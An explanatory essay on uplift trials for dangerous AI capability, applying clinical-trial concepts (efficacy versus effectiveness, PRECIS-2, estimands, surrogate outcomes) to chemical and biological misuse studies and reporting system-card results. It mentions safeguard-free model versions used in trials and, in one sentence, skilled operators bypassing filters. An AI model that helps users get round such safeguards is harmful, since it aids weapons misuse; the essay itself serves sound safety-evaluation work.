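# Measuring Dangerous AI Capability under Controlled and Real-World Conditions

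## Uplift and the two kinds of clinical trial

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and some governments run their own. The results affect whether a company releases the model and how strong its safeguards have to be. Safeguards are the trained refusals and separate filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests.

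The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a short guide from an industry body of large AI developers, covers most of the main forms of evaluation. The cheapest to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions on a subject such as virology. Evaluators put the questions to one model after another and usually grade the answers by machine. A harder test gives the model tools and a whole task to complete on its own. The Forum's companion guide on biology counts these "agentic" tests as benchmarks too. In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists play the part of an attacker and question the model at length, looking for harmful abilities that nobody thought to put in a question set.

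All of this describes the model, but a weapon also needs a person who reads the model's answers, judges them and does the work. A high benchmark score doesn't show how much the model helps that person, so evaluators run randomised trials with people, usually called uplift studies. Uplift is the difference between what people can achieve with access to an AI model and what they achieve without it. Interest in these trials has grown partly because cheaper tests are becoming less informative. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that models were already nearing the top score on many benchmarks, while a trial with people can use harder tasks closer to the real danger.

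The terminology is unsettled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects contradictory definitions of uplift: the UK's AI safety institute ties the word to bad actors and real-world harm, the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between two versions of a model, which doesn't involve human performance. The word also suggests improvement, though a trial can find that access to a model changes nothing or makes people perform worse. It is also unclear whether an uplift trial counts as a "capability evaluation". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reserves that term for tests of the system and classifies studies of deployed AI, which typically involve human subjects, as impact evaluations. An uplift trial falls between the two because it has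 human subjects but often takes place before release.

### The basic trial and how to read its result

The organisers of an uplift trial recruit participants and randomly assign them to two groups. The AI arm gets the model and usually the internet, while the control arm gets the internet but no AI model. Everyone attempts the same task in the same amount of time, and graders count the successes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill, patience and every other trait, including those nobody measured, so a difference too large for chance most likely comes from the model. The control arm has the internet because a real attacker has it too. A comparison with people who had no resources would overstate how much the model adds to a search engine.

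*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends a further condition in which the model attempts the task alone. Subtracting the people's unaided result from the joint result gives the uplift. Subtracting the model's unaided result instead shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on a nearly complete solution that the model produced at the outset.

In a hypothetical trial of 200 biology students, with 100 in each arm, 30 succeed in the AI arm and 20 in the control arm. The percentage-point difference is 30 minus 20, or 10 points. The risk ratio is the success rate in the AI arm divided by the rate in the control arm, which is 30% divided by 20%, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no difference. It helps to have both figures because the ratio alone doesn't show how many more people succeed. If only 3 students had succeeded in the AI arm and 2 in the control arm, the ratio would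 still be 1.5, but the difference would be 1 percentage point, or one extra success for every hundred people who try.

A second trial with other students would give somewhat different counts, so researchers report a range around each figure, usually a 95% confidence interval. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. In the example, the interval runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points for the difference and from 0.92 to 2.46 for the ratio. The first interval includes 0 and the second includes 1, so the result is compatible with a model that adds nothing, but also with one that doubles the success rate. With 1,000 students in each arm and the same success rates, the intervals would shrink to roughly 6 to 14 points and 1.28 to 1.75, and chance alone would no longer be a good explanation for the result.

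Some studies give a credible interval instead. The researchers first write down how plausible they find each possible effect, then revise those judgments using the data. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the starting assumptions and the data. Most people wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way. When the starting assumptions are vague, the two intervals are usually similar.

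An estimate like this means little without the conditions under which it was measured. *Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for reporting both, and the invented result would read roughly as follows: among biology students, assignment to the AI arm raised the success rate on this task by an estimated 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 22) over the period of the trial, compared with the internet alone; applying this result to other people, tasks or models would require more evidence.

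The settings of these studies vary widely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies with human participants on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from 2023 to 2026. One randomised exercise with 15 teams found no significant uplift from a language model. A study of 57 novices working at a computer found that access to models multiplied their accuracy by 4.16. A 2025 pilot in a working laboratory had ten participants, five in each arm. The models improved greatly over those years, which must account for some of the spread. But the designs differ so much that the results could not be read as one series even if every study had used the same model. Medical researchers met the same problem long ago in testing drugs, and they have a way of describing it.

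### The drug before radiotherapy

In *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*, the French statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch (1967) complained that most trials of treatments went wrong at the first step, because the investigators had not decided which of two problems they wanted to solve. Their example was a hypothetical cancer drug that doctors believe makes a tumour more sensitive to radiation. Patients take the drug for 30 days and start radiotherapy on day 31. The investigators want to compare them with patients who have radiotherapy alone, and must decide when those patients should start.

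To learn whether the drug makes radiation work better, the trial has to make the control group wait 30 days as well. *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* explains that both groups then have radiotherapy at the same point and differ only in the drug. Schwartz and Lellouch named this the explanatory approach. In their pragmatic approach, the aim is to choose a treatment for the next patient, or in their words to answer "which of the two treatments should we prefer?" The control group then starts radiotherapy at once, because no doctor who had decided against the drug would leave a tumour untreated for a month.

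The two trials measure different quantities. The survival rate is *D* with the drug followed by radiotherapy, *W* with a 30-day wait followed by radiotherapy, and *N* with immediate radiotherapy. The explanatory trial estimates *D* − *W* and the pragmatic trial estimates *D* − *N*. The gap between those results is *N* − *W*, the harm done by waiting. If the drug does good but waiting does more harm, *D* is above *W* and below *N*. The trials would then correctly show that the drug works and that patients nevertheless do better with immediate radiotherapy and no drug.

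If waiting for radiotherapy never helps, each trial can sometimes happen to answer the other's question. If the drug does no better than delayed radiotherapy alone, it will also do no better than immediate radiotherapy, so doctors can reject it. If it does better than delayed radiotherapy, they still don't know whether to choose it over immediate radiotherapy. In the pragmatic trial, the drug must have an effect if it beats immediate radiotherapy, but if it loses, either the drug could be useless or the delay could have cancelled its benefit. *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials* notes that no trial with two groups can answer both questions reliably here, but that a trial with both kinds of control group could.

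The same article has an example closer to the problem with AI, because the result depends on how people behave. Suppose investigators compare an antibiotic taken twice a day with the same drug taken four times a day. More frequent doses keep the drug's level in the blood steadier, but people forget more pills when they have four to take. Investigators who care only about blood levels can give the twice-a-day group two dummy pills a day, so that everyone has four to remember. Those who want to know what will happen to actual patients leave out the dummy pills, so that the difference in forgetting affects the result.

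Explanatory and pragmatic trials are now more commonly called efficacy and effectiveness trials. An efficacy trial tests whether an intervention can work under favourable, tightly controlled conditions, while an effectiveness trial tests whether it does work when ordinary people use it in ordinary settings. Armitage (1998), in *Attitudes in clinical trials*, credits the terms efficacy and effectiveness to the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane. However, the US Food and Drug Administration uses the two words interchangeably in its guidance, as Muthumaraswamy, Baggott and colleagues (2025) point out in *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention*.

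An uplift trial can take either approach. To test whether a model can help, organisers might switch off its safeguards, teach participants how to prompt it and check that they use it. If they want to know whether it does help in practice, they would give participants the same product the public gets and let them decide whether and how to use it. In an uplift trial, "favourable conditions" are conditions that favour the attacker, and the AI developer presumably hopes for a small effect, whereas a drug company hopes for a large one in its efficacy trial.

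### Nine dimensions

Schwartz and Lellouch began with two radically different kinds of problem, but by the end of their paper conceded that most real problems have elements of both. Armitage thought it more realistic to expect both attitudes to compete within any one trial. People who design and run trials now treat the distinction as a matter of degree on several scales, since a trial can have strict entry criteria and relaxed rules for everything else.

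The standard instrument for this is PRECIS-2, the second version of the Pragmatic-Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary. Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015) developed it with the help of more than 80 trialists, clinicians and policymakers, and describe it in *The PRECIS-2 tool*. Trialists score a trial on nine domains, each from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). The descriptions of the two ends below draw on that paper and on a recent restatement in *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* by Singer and Vincent (2026), who blame pragmatic designs for many of the inconclusive results in their field.

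| Domain | What it covers | Towards 1 | Towards 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | How closely participants resemble the people who would get the treatment in usual care | Narrow entry rules that keep out likely dropouts | Anyone who would ordinarily get it |
| Recruitment | How much extra effort goes into finding participants | Advertisements, mailed invitations, payments | Patients who turn up at ordinary clinics |
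| Setting | How far the place differs from usual care | A single specialist centre | The places where doctors will apply the results |
| Organisation | What staff, skills and resources the treatment takes | Extra staff, training and equipment | Whatever the clinic already has |
| Flexibility of delivery | How much freedom the people giving the treatment have | A strict protocol for dose and timing | Details left to the provider |
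| Flexibility of adherence | How hard the organisers push participants to keep to the treatment | Monitoring, and removal of those who lapse | Ordinary encouragement only |
| Follow-up | How closely the organisers track participants | Frequent extra visits and measurements | No more contact than usual |
| Primary outcome | How much the main result matters to participants | A surrogate outcome: an easier measurement, such as a blood test, that stands in for the result that matters | Something patients care about, such as falls among elderly people |
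| Primary analysis | How much of the data counts | Only participants who followed the protocol | Everyone, in the group the draw gave them (intention-to-treat analysis) |

Real trials score unevenly across the domains. Loudon and colleagues give a British trial of treatments for Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, a 2 for eligibility because a senior hospital specialist had to confirm a diagnosis that a family doctor normally makes. It gets a 1 for primary outcome because three experts graded photographs of the patients' faces. A trial of a self-management course for chronic pain gets a 4 for follow-up and a 5 for analysis. Adding the nine scores gives a total between 9 and 45, but the total hides differences between domains. A trial with a 3 in every domain gets 27, and so does one with four 1s, four 5s and a single 3. The second trial would be very strict in some respects and very loose in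 others, and the tool should alert its designers to that inconsistency.

PRECIS-2 is meant to make designers state what they want to know and then check each choice against that, without favouring either end. This is needed because trialists tend to drift towards the explanatory end without deciding to, as Schwartz and Lellouch had already complained.

The PRECIS-2 domains carry over fairly naturally to uplift trials. Eligibility is whether participants are, say, doctoral biologists or first-year students. Setting is whether they work in a supervised room or at home. Adherence is whether the organisers make the AI arm use the model, and the primary outcome might be a written plan or finished laboratory work. Usual care is harder to translate. PRECIS-2 assumes that one arm receives it, and in an uplift trial the internet-only arm has to stand in. That arm may no longer match what an attacker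 would otherwise use, depending on which AI models are already available to anyone.

### Efficacy is not internal validity

Efficacy is easy to confuse with internal validity. Efficacy is a property of the treatment, the effect it has under ideal conditions. Internal validity is a property of the study and concerns whether the difference it found really came from the treatment. A trial can therefore be designed to measure efficacy and still have poor internal validity. Muthumaraswamy and colleagues regard trials of psychedelic drugs as efficacy trials, with selected patients and strict protocols, yet they find the internal validity highly questionable because participants very often work out whether they got the drug, and their expectations then probably inflate the result. A loose, pragmatic trial with sound randomization and few missing results can have excellent internal validity. PRECIS-2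 does not assess internal validity, and Loudon and colleagues tell readers to use other tools for it.

Uplift trials face particular threats to internal validity. *Principles and Guidelines* lists control participants secretly using a chatbot and a provider updating the model partway through the study. Secret use would normally shrink the measured difference, and it can happen in either kind of trial.

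Effectiveness and external validity make up the other pair. Effectiveness is the effect under usual conditions in a particular place. External validity is how far a result holds for people, settings, tasks and models other than those studied. *Making trials matter* (Treweek and Zwarenstein, 2009) describes a pragmatic Dutch trial of a self-help website for problem drinkers, which admitted only people with internet access. That requirement excluded few people in the Netherlands, where 88% of the population was online, but in Poland just under 30% was. A Polish health official therefore could not have relied on the result, even though the trial measured effectiveness among the Dutch.

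Random assignment does not make a trial's results apply outside the trial, as Treweek and Zwarenstein stress. They cite a survey that checked people with asthma against the entry rules of the 17 major trials behind an international treatment guideline. In the median trial, 4% of those with current asthma would have qualified. With AI, the intervention itself also keeps changing. A trial could score 5 in every domain and still provide little evidence about a model released six months later.

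AI researchers have already made some use of this distinction, at first for tools that help developers find and fix ethical problems, such as software that checks whether a model treats some groups unfairly. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications on 27 such tools. It separated efficacy (whether the tool can work) from effectiveness (whether it has an impact when people use it) and found that most evaluations went no further than usability, typically in small lab studies. A study in which one engineer completes a tutorial can show that the software is usable, but not whether her team ships a fairer system, because that depends on what happens among her colleagues afterwards.

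## What quantity an uplift study estimates

Developers and researchers answer the question "How dangerous is this model?" with at least four different quantities, so anyone who designs a test of dangerous capability has to decide which quantity to measure.

Solo performance is what the model achieves with no person involved, such as its score on a set of virology questions. Best-case performance is what the best-prepared operator achieves with the model, the operator being whoever uses it to carry out the task. That might be a trained biologist who has practised with it for months and connected it to specialist software. The effect of access is the average gain from giving a group of people the model, and a trial with two arms measures it directly:

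effect of access = mean outcome of those assigned access − mean outcome of the controls

The remaining quantity is the number of extra successes to expect in the world, which depends on who tries. If *n* is the number of people of a given type who make an attempt, and *u* is the uplift for that type (the rise in their chance of success), then:

expected extra successes = *n*₁*u*₁ + *n*₂*u*₂ + …, with one term for each type of operator

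Suppose 1,000 novices try to make a weapon and the model raises their chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and 20 trained scientists try and the model raises theirs by 10 points. The expected number of extra successes is 1 among the novices and 2 among the scientists. A trial that recruited only novices would be very unlikely to detect such a small effect, and it would miss the group responsible for most of the added harm. Trials can estimate *u* for the people they recruit, but nobody has good figures for *n*. The sum also treats *n* as fixed, but an easy-to-use model could lead people to try who never would have without it, and all of their successes would be extra.

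These quantities can change independently. A new filter could reduce the effect of access for most people without changing best-case performance, because a skilled operator can bypass it. A newer model could also answer virology questions better than an older one and still not help novices, if they couldn't follow either model's advice.

### The case for measuring what users gain

Most published safety tests report how the model performs on its own. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that developers also routinely measure users' uplift on harmful tasks, which it calls "harmful capability uplift". It argues that many safety benchmarks leave out the user and also give higher scores to models with more general ability, so a developer can present ordinary improvement as progress on safety. When people take part in the tests, they usually grade the answers rather than try to use them. Red-teaming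 stops once harmful text appears, so it doesn't show whether a user could have acted on the text or whether a web search would have been as useful.

This is a good argument for putting people in the test, but the measure the paper recommends for success rates, the risk ratio, has weaknesses. The ratio becomes infinite when nobody succeeds unaided, and the paper treats that as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible. But a control arm with no successes doesn't prove that unaided people can't succeed. If all 20 people in a control arm fail, the true unaided success rate could still be almost 14%.

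The ratio also has a ceiling. If 30% of the controls succeed, it can't exceed 3.3. A model that made everyone who used it succeed would raise the success rate by 70 percentage points but still fall short of a ratio of 5, the paper's example of an effect large enough to matter for safety.

The paper says that research on misuse should focus on the worst-case gain for determined bad actors, but a ratio of two group averages describes typical participants. The paper also recommends that researchers vary whatever would strengthen an attacker, such as practice with the model, added tools and more computing time, which would bring a trial closer to an attacker's best-case performance.

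Trials take months, and new models arrive faster than that, so the paper suggests predicting uplift from benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier trials. So far there is little data to fit, since the paper's table of public evaluations has nine entries and four of them give no uplift figure.

### Specifying the estimand

"The effect of access" is a definite quantity only once a study specifies who gets access, to what, for how long and compared with what. Medical statisticians call the exact quantity a study aims to estimate an estimand. As *Are estimands being correctly used?* explains, a full definition covers the treatments compared, the population, the outcome, the summary measure (such as a difference or ratio) and how to handle events after the start that change what the outcome means.

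*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest laboratory trial of uplift so far, shows what such a definition involves. The trial randomised 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. One arm had the internet and the leading models of three companies, without their safety filters, and the other had the internet alone. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core laboratory tasks within eight weeks, and the summary measure was a risk ratio. If any of these details were missing, the result could refer to several different quantities.

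Events after the trial starts are the hardest part. In a drug trial, a patient might stop taking the drug or switch to another one. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), which regulators and drug companies wrote together, calls these intercurrent events and says that investigators shouldn't treat them as flaws to avoid, since they also happen in ordinary practice. In an uplift trial, a participant may stop using the model, a control participant may use a chatbot, or the company may replace the model with a newer one.

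*A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* sets out the five strategies in the guidance. Applied to a woman in the AI arm who stops using the model after a week, they work as follows:

- Under a treatment policy strategy, the researchers count her final result anyway.
- Under a hypothetical strategy, they estimate how she would have done if she had carried on using it.
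- Under a composite strategy, they make giving up part of the outcome, for instance by counting it as a failure.
- Under a while-on-treatment strategy, they count only what she achieved before she stopped.
- Under a principal stratum strategy, they estimate the effect only among people who would keep using the model if they had it.

Researchers have to choose a definition of uplift before they see the data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that they can otherwise switch between definitions until one gives a striking result, which makes false positives more likely.

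### Access and good use

The measured uplift can depend heavily on whether a study estimates the effect of having access to a model or the effect of using it well. In a hypothetical trial, 10% of people succeed at a task unaided and 40% succeed when they use the model well. A quarter of the AI arm uses it well, and the rest get no benefit. The success rate in the AI arm is then 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10%, or 17.5%. The effect of access is therefore 7.5 percentage points, while the effect among those who use the model well is 30 points.

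An intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all participants in the group they were assigned to, gives 7.5 points here. It keeps the two groups comparable. It is also the natural choice for predicting what happens when a company offers a model to the public, because many people with access will use it badly or not at all.

A per-protocol analysis counts only participants who did what the organisers asked. The study doesn't randomise who uses the model well, so good users may differ from the others in other ways. Suppose that the quarter of participants who use the model well are also better scientists, and that 25% of them would have succeeded without it, against 5% of the rest. The control arm, which includes both groups, then averages 10%. If 40% of the good users succeed with the model, comparing them with the whole control arm gives an uplift of 30 percentage points, but the model added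 only 15. The other 15 points come from the good users' greater skill.

Statisticians can sometimes avoid this mistake. In the second version of the example, the AI arm averages 13.75%, so the effect of access is 3.75 points. Dividing 3.75 by one quarter, the share of people who used the model well, gives the correct answer of 15 points. This works because the control arm contains, on average, the same share of people who would have used the model well. *Principles and Guidelines* calls the result the complier average causal effect and recommends reporting it separately from the intention-to-treat effect.

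However, the division is valid only if access has no effect on people who use the model poorly. If bad advice lowers their success rate from 5% to 3%, the calculation gives a gain of 9 points for the good users when the true figure is still 15. The researchers also need a definition of good use that doesn't depend on success, or the reasoning becomes circular. The 15 points is the gain for people who used the model well in this trial. The others might gain more or less than that with training, and a well-prepared attacker might gain much more.

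Hong and colleagues ran both an intention-to-treat and a per-protocol analysis. The results differed most for one individual task, growing human cells. In the intention-to-treat analysis, which included all 153 participants, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the control arm succeeded, with a *p*-value of 0.059. (The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model made no difference.) The per-protocol analysis included only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Their success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the *p*-value fell to 0.025, below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

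The 25 people left out had only four successes, so removing them raised the success rate in both arms and widened the gap from 13.5 to 17.2 points. This is weak evidence of a larger effect, particularly because the test was one-sided, meaning it could detect only a benefit from AI. The 17.2-point gap also doesn't measure the effect among good users, because apart from attendance, the protocol required only that participants use their assigned tools at least once. Total use in the AI arm ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process.

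Medical statisticians still disagree about which estimates deserve prominence. In *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands*, Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues (2026) reply to a proposal by Troxel and colleagues that journals should print only treatment policy estimates in the main article and move the rest to supplements. Troxel's group objects that hypothetical estimates describe situations that didn't occur and rest on assumptions nobody can check. Keene's group answers that treatment policy estimates also need such assumptions whenever outcomes are missing, and that doctors and patients often want to know what a drug does when people take it. Three of the five people in Keene's group work for drug companies, which have an interest in showing a drug at its best, but their reply is sound. It is stronger still for dangerous capabilities, because a determined attacker is unlikely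 to resemble a participant who barely opens the chatbot.

### The comparison group is part of the quantity

Keene and colleagues illustrate their point with a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide. In the placebo group, 19.7% of patients later took other drugs to lower their blood sugar, compared with 4.0% of those on the highest dose of semaglutide. The trial therefore compared semaglutide with a mixture of placebo and other treatments, which probably made the drug look less effective than it would against no treatment.

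Uplift trials have the same difficulty with other sources of help. The invented figures below show how much the result can depend on those sources. In every row, 17.5% of the people with the new model succeed.

| What the control arm has | Controls who succeed | Uplift in points | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet with all AI blocked | 10% | 7.5 | What the model adds to a world without AI |
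| Internet with AI search summaries | 12% | 5.5 | What it adds to an ordinary search |
| The developer's previous model | 15% | 2.5 | What this release changes |
| An open-weight model, which anyone can download | 16% | 1.5 | What withholding the new model could prevent |
| An expert who answers questions | 30% | −12.5 | Whether it can replace a skilled accomplice |

A company deciding whether to release a model has good reason to use the open-weight comparison, because attackers will have the open-weight model whether or not the company releases its own. A government planning its defences needs the total success rate, which can be high even when the difference between two capable models is small.

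Researchers choose very different control conditions. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about 16 uplift studies. Six of the studies were mainly about biology, seven tried in some way to assess worst-case misuse, and the median study had 110 participants. Some studies limited the control group to basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or different software. One practitioner noted that programmers already had code completion before AI assistants, so a measured gain is always relative to some earlier tool.

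Another practitioner described a "boiling frog" problem. If each new model raises the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, a developer that compares each model only with its predecessor will never report an uplift of more than 2.5 points, even though the success rate will have risen by 15 points after six releases. The interviewees wanted researchers to state exactly which technology the model displaces and to agree on standard control conditions for common settings. A trial could also keep one control arm unchanged from year to year and add a second that reflects what people currently use.

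### Leakage and changing models

The organisers must keep the control arm as they defined it. If a fifth of the controls in the first invented trial secretly get the same access as the AI arm and benefit equally, the control rate rises from 10% to 11.5%, and the measured effect falls from 7.5 points to 6. If all of them do so, the measured effect is zero, however much the model helps. One of Paskov's interviewees expected more cheating than in drug trials, since patients in a control group usually can't get the drug. Participants can also pass on what they learned from a model without breaking any rule about using it, for instance when classmates discuss their work.

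To prevent this, Hong and colleagues had participants work on laptops and phones supplied by the study. The control arm's network blocked every AI tool the organisers knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. Controls could read online forums but not post, had no email or messaging, and worked in a separate room from the other arm. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 controls still reported occasionally using AI. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions, but other controls may have used AI without reporting it.

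Other teams offer an amnesty at the end of the study, so that participants can admit to cheating without penalty and the researchers can exclude their data. Paying participants for success makes them try harder, as a real attacker would, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

The model can also change during a study. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing far more requests, though its name stayed the same, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches the whole AI arm at once, the comparison between the arms stays fair, but the estimate is for a product that changed during the study. If participants have different versions at the same time, the AI arm no longer has a single treatment.

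Hong and colleagues deliberately let the available models change during the trial. They added GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. They therefore measured the effect of access to whatever models three companies offered that summer. This suits a study of what novices could do with the leading models of the day, but the effect can't be attributed to any one model.

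Both problems get worse as a study becomes longer and more realistic. In a two-hour session in a supervised room, the organisers can watch every screen, and the model will probably stay the same throughout. Over two months at home, participants have their own phones, friends and colleagues, and companies release updates. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between realism and control. Leakage will tend to make realistic studies understate the effect, while an update could raise or lower the result. Companies could help by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version of the model for the length of a study, though the public may no longer be using that version.

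### Use now and use some years after release

One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study said that people often conflate two questions. The first is "how good are people at using AIs for this task right now?" The second, which is often the one that matters for safety, is how well people would do with the same model after several years of learning to use such systems. The interviewee thought studies should make clear which question they address.

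In the first invented trial, a quarter of people used the model well, and access raised the success rate by 7.5 points. If three quarters learn to use it well over the following years, the success rate in the AI arm rises to 32.5% and the effect of access triples to 22.5 points, with no change to the model. But if ordinary software comes with capable AI by then, people without this particular model will also do better, and the effect of access could shrink while the total danger grows.

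A trial can approximate future users by training its participants and giving them better tools. In effect, it then uses something close to today's best-case performance to forecast what average users will achieve later. The accuracy of that forecast depends on how quickly skills spread, which the later discussion of operators covers, and on tools that don't exist yet. Repeating the trial after a year would help, but the new recruits would have different experience with AI. To separate improvement in the model from improvement in its users, researchers would have to test the original model again in an extra arm, which is possible only if the company still provides it.

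The interviews are better evidence of what goes wrong in these studies than of how often it happens. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked for an AI company. Hong is also a co-author, so the interview study and the laboratory trial aren't fully independent. But the distinction between present and future use doesn't depend on the sample size. That distinction matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers as users become more skilled, but can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

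## Written plans and laboratory work as outcomes

No study of dangerous capability can measure the outcome that matters most, because researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon and count how many succeed. They have to measure a safer surrogate outcome instead, usually a written plan or a piece of harmless laboratory work. Trials of blood pressure drugs often use a surrogate too. They measure blood pressure because strokes are fairly rare, and counting them would require thousands of patients and several years. A surrogate is useful only if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the real outcome.

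### Heart drugs that passed the surrogate test

People who have had a heart attack often get extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, including encainide and flecainide, and many prescribed them believing they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. Investigators first gave patients a drug, then randomised only those whose extra beats it suppressed, either to stay on the drug or to take a placebo. The treatment had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate outcome, suppression of extra beats, in everyone being compared.

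After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), a risk ratio of about 2.4. The investigators stopped that part of the trial early.

The measurement was accurate, since the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. The mistake was to assume that because patients with more of these beats die more often, suppressing the beats would save them. The beats could be a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death. A drug can also have effects that the surrogate doesn't measure, and these drugs could themselves trigger fatal heart rhythms.

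Statisticians check a surrogate by collecting trials that measured both it and the real outcome, then testing whether effects on the surrogate predict effects on the real outcome. Uplift researchers can't do this with weapons. They could run the same check on written plans and harmless laboratory work, but they have very little data to compare. Hong and colleagues surveyed the public studies with human participants and found that most tested written planning or searching for information. The few laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants.

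A trial that scores written plans could overstate the danger from a model, because the user might be unable to carry out a sound plan. It could also understate the danger, because a plan with a serious mistake counts as a failure even though someone doing the work might see that a step had gone wrong, ask the model why and try again.

### Biologists writing a protocol

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the clearest published example of a trial with a written outcome. A system card is the long safety report a developer publishes about a new model. The participants were biologists with doctoral-level training but no expertise in weapons or biodefence. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure, or protocol, for producing a virus that is difficult to make but already described in the scientific literature. The participants who had Mythos Preview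 used a version without its safeguards.

Graders marked each protocol on a 96-point scale that included 18 possible critical failures. Any one of these would make the whole procedure fail, so fewer is better.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview on its own, with extra tools | 5 runs | 4.0 |
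| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with the internet only | 6 | Shown only in a chart |

Anthropic reports that the protocols from the Mythos Preview group were significantly better than those from the internet-only group, and better on average than those written with Opus 4.6. The company had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable, but no group's average was close to that. The best protocol had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete one.

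Every group therefore scored zero on a simple yes-or-no outcome. The failure count shows a difference because it reflects partial quality, and it's hard to know how much that difference matters. If every possible failure were equally likely and independent of the others, an average of 6.6 failures out of 18 would mean that about 0.03% of protocols had none. At 4.3 the figure would be 0.7%, and at Anthropic's threshold of 1.8 it would be 15% (0.9 to the 18th power). Real failures aren't independent, because some writers are better than others and some steps are harder, so these percentages are only an illustration. But they show how the average could fall by a third while almost every plan remained useless, and how a further fall of about the same size could then make a large difference.

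The results are also noisy. People using Opus 4.5 had fewer critical failures than people using the newer Opus 4.6. That may be because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three, or it may be chance. With 10 or 12 people in a group, one or two unusually good biologists can shift the average noticeably.

The runs in which the model worked alone, perhaps the most informative part, scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the people who had the same model. As far as the graders could tell, the biologists added little or nothing to the document. Because the model can produce a written plan without the participant, a trial that grades written plans can end up measuring something close to the model's solo performance, even with human participants and a control arm. In a laboratory the participant still has to do the work, and Anthropic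 stresses that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between writing and execution, because the work is difficult for experts too.

### Newer written exercises

The evaluation tables in Anthropic's later cards don't list the protocol trial, but the company has continued to run written exercises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June, describes one with ten chemists with doctorates, seven of whom had the model while three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift and describes the resulting attack plans as plausible on paper, but says they relied on untested physics and faced scaling problems the model couldn't solve. A control group of three is too small to show how well chemists usually do without the model.

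In another exercise in the same card, five teams of three wrote catastrophic biological scenarios with the model's help. Close examination found critical gaps in every plan. The teams said the model helped least with acquiring and producing the agent, which are also stages where writing a plan is furthest from doing the work.

The result that worried Anthropic most came from a defensive task. Biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the six teams had plant disease specialists, and the other three had general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

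Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with five teams and a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. This time the specialist teams came out slightly ahead, though the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. With so few teams, one strong or weak pair can reverse the order. Both versions compared specialists with generalists when everyone had the model, which can show whether expertise still matters to people who have AI. Because no team worked without the model, Anthropic relied on the graders' estimates and the participants' own impressions to judge how much it added.

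*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of the most recent exercise, from November 2026, as given in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The exercise had two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals, with 16 participants in each. Thirteen participants in one and 14 in the other said that they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far, with any model, has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants may well have needed the model to finish, but finishing a report is much easier than writing one that would work.

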